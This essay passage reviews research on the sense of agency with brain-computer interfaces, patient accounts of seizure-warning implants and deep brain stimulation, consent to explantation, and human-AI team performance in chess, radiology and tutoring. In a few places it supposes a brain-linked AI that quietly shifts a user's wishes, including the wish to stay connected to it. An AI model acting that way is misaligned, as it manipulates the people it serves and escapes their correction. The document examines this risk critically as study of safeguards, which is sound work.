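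Too much help may still weaken the feeling of control. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014) describes a study by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer onto a target. With mild assistance, people still perceived the gap between their click and a tone as shorter than it was. With medium or high assistance, this effect largely disappeared. Knowing that the computer was helping can't fully explain the change, because participants also knew this when the help was mild. According to *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025), assistance that improves performance on an unpredictable device can increase felt control even when people know about it, though perhaps not when they already feel strongly in control without it.

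Telling users about the help is therefore worthwhile, but it may not change how the help feels to them. Users would have to remember that the feeling is unreliable, which is hard to do all day.

### An implant in the motor cortex

Most of this evidence comes from EEG caps or keyboards. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) worked with a man with tetraplegia who had already spent two years using 96 electrodes implanted in his motor cortex. The decoder recognized four movements, such as opening the hand or bending the thumb, and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to produce them. During the experiment, a screen hid his hand and could show a virtual one in its place.

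On each trial he attempted a movement, and the system produced either that movement or its opposite. He then said whether he had generated the movement. When only the virtual hand gave him useful feedback, he said yes on 93.8 percent of matching trials and 5.2 percent of reversed ones. When the feedback came through his muscles, the figures were 97.5 and 8.8 percent.

The researchers also ran trials in which the two kinds of feedback conflicted. He said yes on 68.9 percent of trials when his muscles made the right movement and the virtual hand made the wrong one, and on 52.2 percent when the virtual hand was right and his muscles were wrong. What he felt in his arm therefore influenced his answers somewhat more than what he saw. This is consistent with the cursor experiment, where people had only visual feedback.

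An experienced user with a good implant can evidently tell when the machine does the opposite of what he is attempting. But both accounts predict this, because a reversed movement matches neither his command nor his goal. The researchers didn't run trials in which the decoder misread him and the system made the correct movement anyway, so they couldn't find out whether he would notice help.

Serino and colleagues found that signals in the motor cortex differed depending on whether the participant answered yes or no when asked if he felt in control. The difference began about 270 milliseconds after the decoder identified a movement. Some of it reflected whether the feedback matched the movement. After the researchers removed that effect statistically, the signals still predicted how strongly he felt in control, but they explained at most 3 percent of the variation.

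Before the hand moved, activity in the motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. After the muscles had moved, it looked more like the movement the machine had produced, even when that was the opposite of what he intended. An implant that read brain activity just after acting, to check whether it had done what the user intended, might therefore detect traces of its own action instead.

Bertoni and colleagues reexamined the trials in which the man's muscles and the virtual hand conflicted and his answers were mixed. A rhythm of about eight cycles per second in his motor cortex helped to predict those answers. He was more likely to say that he had caused the movement if it began at certain points in the cycle, and this pattern was detectable about a quarter of a second before the movement. The result is a correlation, so the rhythm may not produce the feeling of having caused the movement,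 but it suggests that his answers depended partly on the state of his brain before the machine acted.

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* that neurons there also respond around the moment a person feels the intention to move. The motor cortex seems to contain information about both the intention and the feeling of having acted on it, but neither records what the software did in between.

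### How much a feeling of control is worth as evidence

The experiments differ most in what the machine did when it stopped following the user.

| Experiment | What the machine did instead | Felt control when it followed the user | Felt control when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serino and colleagues, muscle feedback, 1 person | Made the opposite movement | 97.5% of trials | 8.8% of trials |
| Evans and colleagues, 8 people | Moved the cursor the opposite way | 58–84% of trials | 20–34% of trials |
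| Evans and colleagues, 15 people | Moved the cursor at random | about 85% of trials | 39% of trials |
| Bertoni and colleagues, 30 people | Closed the hand after a random delay | 5.57 out of 9 | 5.75 out of 9 |
| Wen and colleagues, 17 people, longer delays | Discarded wrong commands | Lower | Higher |

Suppose a device follows its user half the time and acts independently the other half. If it acts independently by doing the opposite, as in the first row, a user who feels in control can be about

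97.5 / (97.5 + 8.8) ≈ 92 percent

sure that it followed them. If it moves at random, as in the third row, the figure falls to about 69 percent. In the fourth row, where the hand did what the person was trying to do but without them, the feeling is no better than a coin toss. Felt control can therefore warn people about a machine that works against them, but it gives little warning about one that does what they want on its own initiative.

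Users can also feel that they lack control when they have it. When the cursor followed their brain signals after a delay of 3.75 seconds, people often denied controlling it. A patient might give up on a slow device even though it was doing exactly what the decoder read.

A helpful AI could plausibly take over choices as well as movements while users' sense of control stayed high, but these experiments don't establish that. An arrow told participants where to send the cursor, so the machine took over part of the movement but not the choice of target. People might be more alert if they cared about the outcome, and someone selling a house presumably cares more than someone moving a cursor to the edge of a screen. But real goals are often vague, and vague goals are easy to match. If a person wants "something nice for dinner", almost any decent meal will seem like what they had in mind. And if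 the AI has gradually changed what they want, as with the official and her building permits, the results will still match their wishes.

The samples are small, and most participants were healthy young adults who used the device for a few hours at most. The strongest evidence that users can't tell when the machine is acting for them comes from slow devices. The one person with an implant did much better, though on an easier test. Implants that respond quickly and accurately should make it easier to notice when the machine departs from a command. Patients who live with a device for years may also learn how it tends to behave, and interviews are better suited to reveal this than a yes-or-no question after each movement.

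Users don't have to rely on the feeling, however, because they can test a device by trying to do something it wouldn't predict. Holding still would have exposed the fake third hand, but not software that only corrects mistakes. To detect that, the user has to deliberately make what looks like a mistake. Any of the 17 students could have tried to steer around the square instead of into it, and the dot would not have turned away, but the task gave them no reason to try.

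## How patients with brain devices describe control and identity

Some patients with brain devices have described at length what happened to their control over their lives and their sense of who they are. All of them were ill or disabled, and none had an AI that could reason with them. But hardly anyone has lived with a closer connection between brain and machine, so their accounts are the nearest available evidence of what it would be like to merge with a computer.

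### An implant that warned of seizures

Around 2010 the Seattle company NeuroVista tested an implant in fifteen Australians whose epilepsy did not respond well to drugs. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software learned the patterns that came before each patient's seizures. When a seizure seemed likely, a handheld unit beeped and showed a red light. The device only gave warnings and did not stimulate the brain. The patient decided whether to take medication, lie down or carry on.

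*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen patients. Five spoke for about an hour each, and one answered by email. Four felt more confident or more in control. One of these, Patient 1, said "I could push on and do what I wanted to do", which included playing cricket. Patient 6, the most enthusiastic of the four, said "it was me, it became me". Patient 4 ignored the warnings. Patient 3 said the device made her feel that she had no control, and she became depressed.

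Two of these patients seem to have told their stories again under their own names in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a New Yorker article. Rita Leggett, the sixth and last person the philosopher Frederic Gilbert reached, used almost the same words as Patient 6, and Hannah Galvin's history closely matches Patient 3's. Their accounts help explain why the same device had such different effects.

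Leggett's warnings came about fifteen minutes before a seizure. The first came while she was at the hairdresser, and she had time to get home and into bed. She later took medication whenever the light came on, and so she didn't have seizures. This increased her effective control, because whether she had a seizure now depended on what she did.

Galvin's device was also working correctly. It predicted as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, or about one every 14 minutes, far more than she or her doctors had suspected. If her warnings came as early as Leggett's, the light would have been on almost all the time, and Patient 3 did recall it as "always beeping and always red". A constant warning couldn't help her decide when to lie down. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, it gave her almost no information that could improve her next action, although it did show her how ill she was. Her feeling that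 she had no control was therefore fairly accurate.

The other patients' feelings are harder to check. According to the New Yorker article, the device was remarkably effective for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. Since four of Gilbert's six interviewees felt more confident or more in control, at least one of them probably had a device that predicted less well. That patient may still have benefited from imperfect warnings, or may have gained confidence from just having a warning system. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from interviews whether such feelings are accurate, and that the causes of the changes patients described are hard to isolate.

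### The woman who lost her implant

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. Leggett's implant had to come out because there was no company to replace a battery or repair a broken lead. Her husband asked whether he could do anything to prevent it. Afterwards she felt she had left a part of herself behind.

Papers on the ethics of brain implants often discuss a "Patient R", who lost a seizure-predicting implant against her will. She is almost certainly Leggett, who is also Patient 6, so her case shouldn't be counted as a second example of a patient merging with a device. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with her over six years. She described being more capable of acting while she had the implant, and lasting trauma after its removal. The paper calls this the first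 reported case of its kind and argues that the removal may have infringed her rights.

Leggett's later account is more mixed. In 2020 she wept when an interviewer asked about the device, and said she would love to have another. But she had become seizure-free without it. Before the trial, each seizure had left her too confused to notice the signs of the next one. Now she usually takes a pill when she gets a "flip-floppy" feeling inside, sometimes after asking her husband what he thinks. She lost something she experienced as part of herself, but kept much of the control it had given her, because the implant had only signaled when she should act. If it had detected and suppressed the seizures by itself, she might have had no reason to learn the signs.

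Cassinadri and Ienca argue in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* that one can reasonably describe the implant either as part of the patient's extended mind or as an outside support for thinking that took place in her brain. Under either description, she could do less the day after its removal than the day before.

### "My arm" and whose mistake it was

*What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) is based on interviews with nine people with physical impairments who had tried brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in research. One woman, called Nicole in the paper, went from moving "the robotic arm" to moving "my arm". Only she and a man called Neil had implants. Six others used EEG caps, and the ninth tried a device based on near-infrared light that never worked for him.

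All eight people who got a brain-computer interface (BCI) to work felt that they were the ones acting, but they related to the device in different ways. Nicole thought the robotic arm became hers on about the second day of training. Neil, who also moved a robotic arm with an implant, said it usually felt like using a tool. Mrs. Edlinger, who painted with a BCI at home and had used it more than 100 times, considered it a friendly helper and said she had remained the same person. Neil joked that he was doing his part if Musk wanted everyone to become cyborgs, but nobody seriously described themselves as a hybrid of human and machine.

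The interviewees mostly judged their control by whether the device did what they wanted, as people in the laboratory experiments tended to. One man, Karl, attributed his feeling of control to the high success rate. Another, Walter, thought the device carried out his command about 95 percent of the time, and said he was still the active one when it did something else.

Walter also got cross with himself when a command went wrong, because he thought he hadn't concentrated enough. Wolfgang, another EEG user, felt responsible because a computer doesn't make mistakes on purpose. Zhao and Lin call such self-blame a hallmark of embodiment because people also blame themselves when their own bodies fail them. The interviews don't support this very well. Walter and Wolfgang had used their EEG caps in only three sessions each. The two people with implants had practiced far more and tended to blame the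 equipment. Neil said computers are sometimes "dumb at figuring out what your brains are thinking". Nicole, who felt most strongly that the arm was hers, said that when training went badly the fault was usually in the hardware or software, because her brain "was doing what it was supposed to do".

A simpler explanation is that beginners cannot tell why a command failed. Wolfgang first blamed his concentration, then wondered whether the measurement had been poor or the computer had needed more time. Kögel and colleagues also noticed that people said "I did" about their successes but described failures impersonally, as in "when there was a wrong command". They suggest this may reflect an illusion of control, or just the lack of an established way to talk about such devices.

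Patients who blame themselves for a device's errors could miss a change in its software. If an update began to override Walter's commands one time in fifty, he might try to concentrate harder instead of reporting a fault, because he already expected about one wrong command in twenty and blamed errors on his own attention.

Users also had to control their emotions to operate the device. Rudi used his EEG signals to race a computer character at the Cybathlon, a competition for people with disabilities. He said that getting upset would have changed the signal and that "you completely have to be dead inside". Robert found that if he worried about one mistake, he was likely to make another. This is only a nuisance in a game, but it could be serious if the device were doing something harmful, because the user would be alarmed just when they needed to send a clear command to stop.

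### Deep brain stimulation and feeling like someone else

Leggett's implant gave her information about her brain activity but did not change it. DBS does change brain activity, and it can affect moods and impulses as well as movement. Users can ignore a warning light, as Patient 4 did, much more easily than a sudden rise in their own confidence.

In 2006 Schüpbach and colleagues described Parkinson's patients whose movement had improved but who felt estranged from themselves. *Beyond Technologies of Electroencephalography-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists phrases such patients have used, including "like a robot" and "an electric doll". The New Yorker article gives figures from a French study published in 2006. Two years after implantation, 65 percent of patients had gone through a marriage or relationship breakdown, and 64 percent wanted to leave their careers. Their depression was no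 worse, and their anxiety had, if anything, improved.

A later interview study suggests that patients who see their disease as an intrusion may be most at risk of estrangement after DBS. *I Miss Being Me* (Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, 2017) reported interviews with 17 Australians who had DBS for Parkinson's. Of the 13 who had found the disease an intrusion on their lives, eight described some feeling of estrangement after surgery, and the researchers could not clearly classify the other five. None of the four who had accepted the disease reported any estrangement.

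The researchers call this a strong correlation, but the numbers are small. If the eight estranged patients had been spread at random among the 17, the chance that none of them would be among the four who had accepted the disease is

C(13, 8) / C(17, 8) = 1,287 / 24,310 ≈ 5 percent,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The researchers also interviewed everyone at least a year after surgery, so patients had to remember how they used to feel about their illness. Someone who now feels like a different person may remember the past differently too.

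Gilbert and colleagues distinguish two kinds of estrangement. In deteriorative estrangement, patients feel that they have lost control of themselves. Patient 4 in their study became impulsive, developed mania and attempted suicide, and her children said they no longer recognized her. In restorative estrangement, which was more common, patients feel stronger, or more like their old selves, but misjudge what they can do. Patient 9 felt 15 years younger, tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair.

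Many patients spoke of the device as part of themselves, and one said "I charged myself up this morning". Yet some who felt this way still had periods of estrangement. Embodiment, or accepting a device as part of oneself, is therefore weak evidence that a person's wishes are still their own.

While clinicians were adjusting her stimulator, Patient 7 set off on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away. She knew that she was not behaving like herself, but said that "there was nothing I could do about it". She could tell that the stimulation was responsible because someone had turned it up that day and the effect was sudden, whereas her drugs "creep up on you". Like the official whose views shifted by a few points a month, she might not have noticed the same change if it had taken a year.

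A closed-loop stimulator adjusts itself in small steps, so patients may not be able to name a day when the stimulation was turned up. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring, since patients interviewed about a closed-loop implant already in clinical use for epilepsy have not reported that it changed their personality or how they saw themselves. But this does not show that they could tell when the device was acting. The implant also has a narrow task, responding to the beginnings of a seizure, and nobody would expect it to affect someone's opinions.

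People who receive DBS for psychiatric illness may find it harder to say what has changed, because doctors are trying to alter their mood. *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports interviews in which one recipient felt "more like my true self" and another thought that people change all the time. Even those who welcomed the changes often had trouble adjusting to them. One had been "completely off the grid" for more than two years and complained that nobody tells patients how to restart their lives.

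### Stimulation, illness, drugs or recovery

That complaint is about recovery, not about an electrode controlling anyone's mind. Sceptics mainly object that reports of personality change often fail to separate the two. Gilbert, one of these sceptics, has argued with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen that claims that DBS changes personality went well beyond the evidence. His study of the 17 Parkinson's patients likewise concludes that DBS alone does not directly cause estrangement.

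The literature still contains far more opinion than data. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of ten years of work, included 65 literature reviews, commentaries and similar pieces, ten interview studies, and only two original articles with quantitative data. In 2023, *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* noted that there had been no in-depth studies of what depression patients experienced with deep brain stimulation. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) points out that there is no generally accepted definition of personality, so two researchers can agree about everything a patient did and still disagree about whether the patient's personality changed.

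One of the better quantitative studies supports the sceptics. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 49 Parkinson's patients and their care partners. The researchers asked about the characteristics each patient most feared losing, such as a sense of humor or patience, instead of giving everyone the same personality test. Patients and care partners rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics, and both groups' ratings rose after surgery. The care partners' ratings are particularly useful because a person whose judgment had changed might not notice the change.

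However, an average can hide a few bad outcomes. If 45 patients improved by 10 points each and four got worse by 30, the average would still rise by

(45 × 10 − 4 × 30) / 49 ≈ 6.7 points.

The study also asked about traits that patients feared losing, so it might miss unexpected new ones. For example, Patient 9 became too confident about moving furniture, which she probably had not worried about before surgery.

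When someone does change after surgery, there are at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | How it could change someone | How researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | The current acts on circuits involved in mood and impulse | Vary the settings without telling the patient |
| Illness | Parkinson's can alter mood and personality as it progresses | Follow similar patients who have not had surgery |
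| Medication | Parkinson's drugs can cause impulsive behavior, and doctors often lower the dose after surgery | Compare patients whose doses changed with patients whose doses did not |
| Recovery | The patient no longer needs a spouse who has been a carer for years | Interview couples before surgery and several times afterwards |

A study that compares people only before and after surgery mixes all four. Adding similar patients who are still waiting for an operation at least removes the usual course of the illness:

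effect of surgery ≈ change with surgery − change without it.

If irritability rises by six points among patients who have the operation and by four among those still waiting, surgery accounts for about two points. That difference could come from the device's electrical current, a lower dose of medication or arguments at home.

Existing evidence suggests that illness and recovery explain a good deal of the change in patients' personality and sense of self. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarizes a 2020 study by Thomson, based on interviews with 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months later. Personality changes were most noticeable where the disease had progressed. The illness had already altered some patients' sense of self, and deep brain stimulation helped restore it.

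Recovery could also explain some of the broken marriages in the French figures. According to *Subthalamic Stimulation Improves Short-Term Satisfaction with Life and Treatment in Parkinson’s Disease* (2024), Schüpbach and colleagues suggested that successful surgery had changed patients' lives too suddenly. The 2024 study itself found that patients' depression and anxiety improved after DBS, but their satisfaction with social relations did not. Gilbert similarly suspected that some couples had built their relationship around the illness and had little left once the illness receded.

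Patient 7's case is still the clearest evidence for an effect of stimulation itself, because her behavior changed on the same day as her settings. The sceptics' arguments suggest that such effects are less common than the early reports implied, but they don't rule out that a stimulator can influence what someone wants to do.

### When a changed self is a harm

Postan argues that even a real change in someone's identity may be good for them. In her narrative account, people's identities consist of the stories they tell about who they are. These stories have to fit their bodies, histories and relationships. A good story is coherent, makes sense to other people, matches the person's experience and is bearable to live with. It can also include a dramatic change.

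Postan uses this account to reinterpret the interviews with epilepsy patients. Gilbert and colleagues think Patient 6 became estranged from her former self, and they find this ethically troubling even though she welcomed it. They take her remark that "nothing could stop me" as a sign that she had a distorted view of her abilities. Postan suggests that she may instead have reached a new stage of the same life, in which she was more comfortable as someone with epilepsy.

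Postan's reading seems better here. Patient 6 said she could now bake and shower safely, and if she was Leggett, this was true, because her seizures had stopped. Patient 9 felt equally capable but could not move the pool table. Both women felt transformed, but Patient 6 had gained abilities that other people could check.

Postan thinks the warnings not only distressed Patient 3 but also threatened her ability to live with who she was, since she had never thought of herself as an epileptic. Gilbert and colleagues recommend preparing patients for such changes, and think it may be permissible to refuse experimental implants to people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. Postan adds that preserving someone's existing story about themselves isn't always in their interest. If Patient 3 was Galvin, her old story left out up to a hundred seizures a day, which might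 have mattered if she had wanted to drive.

Postan also argues that unreliable information about one's own brain is unlikely ever to be valuable, even if it is welcome, because later experience may contradict a story built on it. This standard is useful for a device that predicts seizures, because the patient can check whether they happen. It gives less protection against an AI with aims of its own. The official's story about the building permits would be coherent and easy to live with, and she might never find out that it was wrong, since its only error would be about why the AI had made its proposals.

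### Agreeing in advance to removal

Trial participants usually agree before surgery that doctors will remove the device when the trial ends. Zhao and Lin argue that this agreement can lose some of its moral force once a participant has lived with the implant, even though the original consent may have been valid. The participant agreed to the removal of a medical device, but may later face losing something they rely on and experience as part of how they act, and nobody could have told them beforehand what that would be like.

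Many medical treatments change people in ways they couldn't have foreseen. Zhao and Lin think long-term implants differ because the device is coupled directly to the brain, the person depends on it and experiences it as part of themselves, and removing it takes away one of their ways of acting. They propose asking participants for consent again at set points, such as once they can use the device reliably and shortly before the trial ends. Participants could also leave a study without giving up the implant. If the device had become part of someone's embodied self, the default would be to let them keep it.

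That default would have exceptions. An ethics committee would first ask how integrated the device had become, then whether it was safe to keep, what the participant wanted, and whether anyone could maintain it. Zhao and Lin acknowledge that leaving an implant in place has risks, including infection, unpaid maintenance costs, unhealthy dependence, and being unable to receive a better device later. Their approach alone would not have saved Leggett's implant, because NeuroVista no longer existed to support it, but it would at least have required someone to plan for that before the surgery.

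Institutions can unintentionally make removal the easier choice. Hubei Province in China lists a standard fee of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive brain-computer interface, but there is no corresponding arrangement for supporting people who keep theirs. Zhao and Lin worry that this subtly pressures patients to agree to removal.

Patients may want to keep a device that isn't helping them. The New Yorker article describes a woman in a trial of DBS for depression who felt dramatically detached from herself after surgery and became suicidal. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant. She refused because she thought it might still work, and they told her that she wasn't competent to decide. Gilbert, who had received long and apparently rational emails from her, thought that removing it would arguably violate her rights. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*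 (2025) objects that this idea of "forced explantation" seems to overlook doctors' duty to prevent unnecessary harm. It is hard to say who was right without knowing how much the stimulation influenced her refusal.

This uncertainty would be much worse with a brain-linked AI. Zhao and Lin give substantial weight to what a competent person wants now, because that person has experience their earlier self lacked. That seems right for a seizure-warning device, which influences whether its user values it only by being useful. But if an AI had shaped what its user wanted, it might also have shaped the user's wish to keep it. Under Zhao and Lin's proposal, that wish would count in favor of leaving the AI connected.

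A person could try to guard against this by signing an agreement meant to hold even if they later change their mind. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. Zhao and Lin, citing work by Hurst and Bobier, reject such contracts for BCI research because they let a less informed earlier self overrule a more informed later one. But Ulysses had a good reason for his contract. He knew in advance that the song would change what he wanted, so his pleas while he heard it were poor evidence of what was good for him.

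Temporary disconnection might be a reasonable compromise. A user could agree beforehand to spend one month a year without the AI and decide about the following year at the end of that month. The break wouldn't undo changes already part of their outlook, but it would give them time to discuss the decision with other people without the AI taking part. Disconnecting would be easy with a device like Leggett's, since she could leave the handheld unit at home, as she did on her wedding day. But a month without a stimulator could be dangerous for someone whose severe depression it was controlling.

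### What carries over to healthy people

Patients who gained control mostly gained it over an illness or disability. Leggett wanted to stop having seizures, and Neil wanted to play video games again. Each device removed an obstacle to something the person already wanted. A healthy person linked to an AI would have fewer such obstacles, and the AI would more often help decide what to do. Patients' enthusiasm is therefore good evidence that people can welcome a brain device, but it does little to show that they would stay in control of one that helped make their decisions.

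Patients could also check their devices more easily than people could check an AI that recommends a career or a political party. Leggett had been having a seizure about once a week since she was 18. After three months of effective warnings, she would have had a dozen fewer, which would be hard to explain by a feeling of confidence alone. Someone who follows an AI's recommendation has nothing similar to count, because they can't see how their life would have turned out if they had chosen alone.

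The attachment that some patients felt would probably carry over to healthy users of an AI link, since it doesn't seem to depend on being ill, and people can become attached to a device that does much less than an AI. The dependence on a company would probably carry over too. A healthy user whose work and friendships relied on the link could be badly affected if the supplier went bankrupt, raised its price or withdrew the model. A supplier that knew the user could no longer manage without the link would have considerable power over them.

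Healthy users would also face the risks of brain surgery and unwanted changes in mood. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) calls for a halt to implants for non-medical use until researchers properly understand their effects on the mind. One concern is that people could face a barrage of stimuli they can only weakly control. The case for waiting is stronger for healthy users than for patients like Nicole, who would lose abilities in the meantime.

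The interviews may also give too favorable an impression. Kögel and colleagues could interview only people who had joined BCI studies, and several valued the company and recognition as much as the technology. Nicole missed her co-workers more than the robotic arm. Gilbert sometimes stops hearing from patients with poor results, and he knows of a number who killed themselves after receiving an implant. Interviews with a few dozen willing volunteers can show that an experience is possible, but not how common it would be among millions of customers.

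Some of the clearest evidence of change came from other people. Patient 4's family told her they grieved for the person she used to be, and Patient 6 in the same study came to see that his new energy was causing problems in his marriage. Relatives could also point out changes in a healthy person with an AI link, provided they had known the person well beforehand and did not rely on the same AI.

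## What happens to human judgement when the AI is the stronger partner

People who work with AI at a keyboard constantly have to decide whether to trust its judgment over their own. The patients never faced this decision because none of their implants could reason, so the nearest evidence on whether a linked human would still contribute anything comes from experiments on how well keyboard users make it. A brain link might change how quickly the human and the AI exchange information, but the AI would still be better at the task.

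### Teams of people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did a task alone, how well the AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. To compare tasks with different kinds of scores, they expressed each difference as roughly

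g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation.

Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. A manager who cared only about the score would, on average, have done better to use only the stronger partner.

Team performance depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better at the task than the AI, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Teams also did worse than the stronger partner alone when choosing among fixed options. They seemed to do better than the stronger partner when creating something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance.

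Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and all of it is now old. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
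| 95% confidence interval for the comparison with the better partner | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The intervals overlap, so the table doesn't show that teams are getting worse. Only 54 of the newer experiments tested the AI alone, and without the outliers among them the loss shrinks to −0.20. Peer review is slow, so many of the experiments presumably used weaker models than today's. Teams did better when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. This is a correlation across studies, but a plausible reason is that people who handle only the parts they are good at have fewer chances to make the rest worse.

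In one experiment from the 2024 collection, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so the combination was less accurate than the AI alone. In the same set-up, people identifying birds with an equally accurate AI scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

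Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. Then

team's accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h − a × f.

People corrected 17 more answers per hundred than they spoiled with the birds, but spoiled four more than they corrected with the hotel reviews. As the AI improves, a person has to be much more selective about when to disagree with it. Suppose a person can correct half of an AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, the person still helps as long as they spoil fewer than about 18 percent of its correct answers. If it is right 99 percent of the time, that limit falls to about half a percent.

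These experiments measure accuracy, usually on questions with an agreed answer, whereas control is about whose wishes prevail. Someone who always defers to the AI scores better than someone who wrongly overrules it, but only the person who overrules it changes the outcome. Always deferring is fine for identifying birds, but less so for deciding which patients to treat first, where the person might have a different view of what matters. An employer who sees only the scores has the same reason to remove the person in both cases, so the argument from competition applies here too.

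### How long people were useful in computer chess

World chess champion Garry Kasparov responded to losing a 1997 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue by introducing "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer to extend their own analysis. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) dates this form of the game to 1998. From 2005 to 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, programs and teams of both, known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently took first place, although the programs were already stronger than any human.

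Two American amateurs with three computers won the 2005 event. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov, who attributed their win to their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into positions. He concluded that weak players who used computers with a good process could beat a strong computer alone, or a strong player who used a computer with a worse process.

The teams' advantage was probably modest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later chess program to evaluate freestyle games and games between computers from the same years. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 best performances when ranked by how often their moves matched the program's top choice. But their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

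People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move and may consult programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes beating the reigning Russian champion in 2017 with a new move that was "human inspired and computer confirmed". Both people and programs had missed the move because it seemed to lose a piece at a shallow search. Within a few years, programs based on neural networks had made such discoveries very rare. Edwards won the world championship final that ran from 2020 to 2022, and one of his wins in it came from a clerical error.

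Records kept by CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show that the share of drawn games rose from 58.9 percent in the 2007–2010 world final to 93.4 percent in the 2017–2019 final. The share fell slightly in Edwards' final, but only because one competitor lost 13 of 16 games. At most four of the other 120 games had a winner.

A draw doesn't prove that the people added nothing, since two slightly improved computers would probably draw as well. But by about 2018 a person's contribution could hardly ever produce a win. The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought that the era of useful teams had lasted "barely a decade" (quoted in avturchin, *Gwern about centaurs*, 2018). People had often contributed by choosing which program to follow when several disagreed, but by 2024 a program was making that choice too (Marginal Revolution, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, 2024).

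A commenter objected to Gwern that chess may not be a good guide to other work, because it has limited options and players can see the whole position. Gwern replied that supporters of human-AI teams had been happy to generalize from chess while the teams were winning. That is fair, but chess is also unusual in that everyone agrees on what counts as winning, which matters more for control. Someone running a school with an AI's help still has to decide what the school is for, however strong the AI is.

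Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to study why a weaker partner stops helping. They paired Maia, a chess program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose which one to play. The researchers counted a win as one point and a draw as half a point.

When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points a game and Leela alone 0.35. With a powerful chess program as manager, the team averaged 0.50. It averaged 0.54 with a manager that had received no chess instruction and couldn't see the suggested moves, but had learned from the results of many games which partner to rely on in which positions.

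Neither manager could improve on Leela alone once Leela was much stronger than Maia. However, a third manager, which could simulate the opponent's replies, still found valuable moves among Maia's suggestions. This suggests that the weaker partner's move was sometimes better, but that a manager couldn't identify those cases without looking ahead.

### Accepting bad advice

People can also fail to use the judgment they have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own evidence points the other way. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in a 2023 study in *Radiology*. They had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most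 experienced, the figures were 82 and about 45 percent.

Although the radiologists had the image in front of them and were trained to read it, their agreement with the AI was poor evidence that they had checked its advice, even for many of the experts. If a hospital required a radiologist to sign every result, no one could tell from the signatures whether the images had been examined carefully.

People sometimes trust an AI too much, and sometimes ignore its good advice because they dislike automation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe both problems. Because both occur, just telling people to be more skeptical could make a team perform worse. A better precaution is to have the person record a verdict before seeing the AI's. The two can then discuss any disagreement, and the team can check the records to see how often the person was right. This only works while the person can still reach a sensible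 verdict alone.

### Losing the skill needed to check

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether help from AI affects people's ability to work without it. Nearly a thousand high-school students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints, or with neither. Compared with students who practiced without AI, those who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice but 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

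The students were learning a new skill, so the experiment doesn't show how fast an experienced professional would lose an old one. The two meta-analyses don't show this either, because they measure how well teams perform, not what happens to the people afterwards. The experiment does show that good results with an AI can hide a lack of skill until somebody takes the AI away.

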